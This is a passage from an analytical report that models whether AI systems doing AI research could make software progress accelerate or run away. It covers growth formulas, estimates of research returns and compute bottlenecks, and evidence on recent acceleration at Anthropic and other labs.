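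Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI systems first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The delays also grow if extra compute produces less progress at larger scales, as their data weakly suggest. Including this effect lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

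The forecast assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth, on the grounds that the adjustment's half-life is only months. That is right if λ is near one. But if λ is 0.4 and compute is the only input, growing at 0.65 a year, the half-life is 2.7 years (own calculation), so the first delays would probably be smaller than forecast.

### When AI systems supply the labour

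Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let K be the compute that runs them, growing at g_K. If a more efficient model also takes proportionally less compute to run, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support. Research labour is then proportional to the product of A and K:

g_L = g_A + g_K

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also makes labour proportional to the level of software, with compute fixed. Substituting the expression for g_L into the steady-rate formula gives

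g_A = r[ε g_E + (1−ε)(g_A + g_K)]

Collecting the terms in g_A on the left gives

g_A = r[ε g_E + (1−ε) g_K] / [1 − r(1−ε)]

At the baseline, r(1−ε) is 0.32. With both kinds of compute growing at 1.3, the numerator is 1.25 and the denominator 0.68, so g_A is about 1.8 a year. Efficiency would grow sixfold each year and double every 4.5 months.

The denominator accounts for the feedback. A 10 percent rise in A adds 10 percent to research labour, which adds about 3.3 percent to research effort and eventually another 3.2 percent to A. That second gain in A leads to a third gain of about 1 percent, and so on. Together, the gains add up to 1/0.68, or 1.47, times the original gain (own arithmetic).

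Partial automation gives a smaller speed-up. If AI had a weight of one half in a Cobb–Douglas index of human and AI research labour, the steady rate would be 1.4, or fourfold a year (own arithmetic).

Without growth in compute, the steady rate of algorithmic progress with AI researchers is zero, because the AI workforce grows only as fast as its own software improves. The rate is 0.27 with human staff growing at 0.85 a year. In practice, AI researchers might still make far faster progress than human staff for years, since their numbers could start very high and human staff cannot keep more than doubling every year.

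### Where the steady rate disappears

The formula makes sense only if r(1−ε) is below one. Putting the AI workforce into the differentiated law of motion shows why:

(dg_A/dt)/g_A = λ[ε g_E + (1−ε) g_K] − [β − λ(1−ε)] g_A

When β is larger than λ(1−ε), or equivalently when r(1−ε) is below one, faster progress slows itself down and g_A settles. When β equals λ(1−ε), the last term vanishes. Progress then continues at a constant rate if compute is fixed, but if compute grows at 1.3 and λ is 0.4, g_A doubles every 16 months. When β is smaller than λ(1−ε), each gain speeds up later gains and A reaches infinity at a finite date. No real system can do that, so a ceiling on efficiency, a shortage of compute or a change in the exponents must stop this first.

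The next table gives the steady doubling time for several values of r and ε when both kinds of compute grow at 1.3 (my calculations).

| r | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 0.96 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | no steady rate | 13 days | 2 months |
| 2 | no steady rate | no steady rate | 1 month |
| 4 | no steady rate | no steady rate | no steady rate |

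An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to determine whether progress would run away. The critical value of r is 1/(1−ε), which is 1.25 when ε is 0.2 and 3 when ε is two thirds, and budgets are consistent with any ε in that range.

Crossing the critical value also does little to determine timing. With r at 4, ε at two thirds, a fixed stock of chips and an initial doubling time of one month, the equation's solution reaches infinity after 17 months if λ is 1, but after 3.6 years if λ is 0.4 (own arithmetic).

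### The case for acceleration on fixed chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the fullest case that software progress could accelerate without more compute, in the Forethought article that estimates r at 1 to 4. They start with Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r for five fields, which range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for logic solvers, with 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, because the median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent.

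Eth and Davidson then argue that these figures are too low for AI. Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster inference multiply the gains in training efficiency, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. Software also gives AI systems new abilities, which a measure based on old benchmarks misses, and they think this could plausibly double r again. Both adjustments are guesses, and much of the argument depends on them, since four of the six values they start from are below 2.

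The article's numerical example starts with AI systems that do all the research and double software efficiency in the first month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. The example leaves out duplicated work and gives compute no weight.

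Eth and Davidson account for compute separately, by using a lower range of 0.5 to 2 for fixed chips. They expect AI researchers to work around a shortage of experiments. An abundant workforce could check code for bugs before each run, stop runs as soon as the result was clear, and put more effort into methods that need little compute, such as prompting. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

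Training time could also slow an acceleration, because each new generation of automated researchers might need months of training. One proposed solution is for developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a lab could finish in a third of the time and still use the remaining factor of 10 to build a stronger model. Training time would then delay an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it, provided that each run could be shorter than the last.

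### How much compute's weight takes away

Ho and Whitfill reply that the growth of AI labour can count only in proportion to labour's weight in research. With ε at two thirds, that cuts the relevant return to a third of r. Their own estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and all their other estimates of r also fall below one. In the numerical example with r at 3, progress would no longer explode, and each doubling would take as long as the one before (this report's calculation, with λ at 1).

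The same cut turns Forethought's original range of 1 to 4 into 0.33 to 1.33, so acceleration remains possible at the top of that range. Applying the cut to the range of 0.5 to 2 would count the compute shortage twice.

Eth and Davidson counter that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed chips can run more and more experiments. That is probably true, but it was also true in the past, so the historical estimate of r already includes it, which weakens the counterargument. If each doubling of A doubled the number of experiments a chip could run, past research effort would have grown at 1.89 a year instead of 1.15, lowering r to 0.59. Runaway progress would then require only r above one, but r would be further from one, and the steady rate with AI labour would still be 1.8 (own arithmetic).

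Frontier experiments may need ever more compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, past research effort grew at only 0.28 a year and r was 3.9. Under Cobb–Douglas, r(1−ε) is then 1.3, enough for runaway progress with a fixed supply of chips (own arithmetic). But Whitfill and Wu, counting the same way, estimated an elasticity of substitution near zero, in which case extra labour would achieve almost nothing, so the same growth record is compatible with either outcome.

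Between those extremes, Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers mildly complementary inputs, with ρ at −0.2 in the CES formula (σ of 0.83). Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. This maximum depends heavily on compute's initial weight. Equal weights give 2^5, or 32, but a compute weight of two thirds gives 1.5^5, or about 8, and if λ is also 0.4, the rate of progress would only slightly more than double (own arithmetic).

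I think Ho and Whitfill's correction goes in the right direction, since labs would not spend so much on experiments if thinking could easily replace them. Its size is much less certain, because the factor of three is based on today's budgets, which reflect a scarcity of skilled human researchers. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the growth model has never been tested on a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

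### Has AI already changed the path?

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for runaway progress in terms a lab could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built on the combined benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Raising ln A by one raises the index by about 6.5 points. When r is 1, acceleration sustains itself if those 6.5 points raise ln R by more than one, so each point has to increase research effort by at least 15 percent.

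Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and ln 4 divided by 16 is about 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, and if labour has a weight of one third, research effort rises by only about 3 percent per point (own arithmetic).

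The 9 percent might still exceed the threshold, for two reasons. It is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be increasing. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2, as Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold yearly efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls to 7.7 percent (own arithmetic).

A second method multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by γ, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the current one. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of research spending to reach the threshold (own arithmetic). OpenAI says that coding inference's share of its research compute rose 100-fold in six months, which shows how quickly spending can move in that direction. That growth rate cannot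 last, because if the share has reached even 2 percent, it can rise at most another 50-fold. After that, K can grow only as fast as the lab's total research compute.

There is also direct evidence that AI systems have limits as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe METR tests in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one from a paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a single comparison, but it involves the kind of work the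 formula assumes AI can already do.

Google DeepMind's own assessment fits these results. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and reports that AI is automating some components while people remain involved.

The strongest evidence of a change comes from Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data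 are analysed, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

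Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in the public version of an August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

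Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. A precise factor such as 1.9 therefore deserves some caution.

The baseline formula cannot easily explain the index rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute grew at 1.3 a year throughout, then effective compute grew at 2.4 a year on the old path. It would now have to grow at about 4.6, with software contributing 3.3, three times its old rate. Full automation at the baseline raises the steady rate of software progress only to 1.8, which would make the index rise 1.3 times as fast as before (own arithmetic).

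Progress could temporarily exceed the steady rate. Research effort would have to be three times what it would otherwise have been if λ is 1, and 15 times if λ is 0.4. If all of that came from labour with a weight of one third, Anthropic would need the equivalent of 26 times its expected research workforce with λ at 1, and about 3,400 times with λ at 0.4 (own arithmetic). A lab that runs very large numbers of agents could conceivably reach 26 times, but not 3,400 times, at least while people still direct most of the research. If METR's central figure is right and the index measures software progress fairly, λ is probably well above 0.4 or compute's weight well below two thirds. The lower figure of 1.4 would be much easier to reconcile with the baseline.
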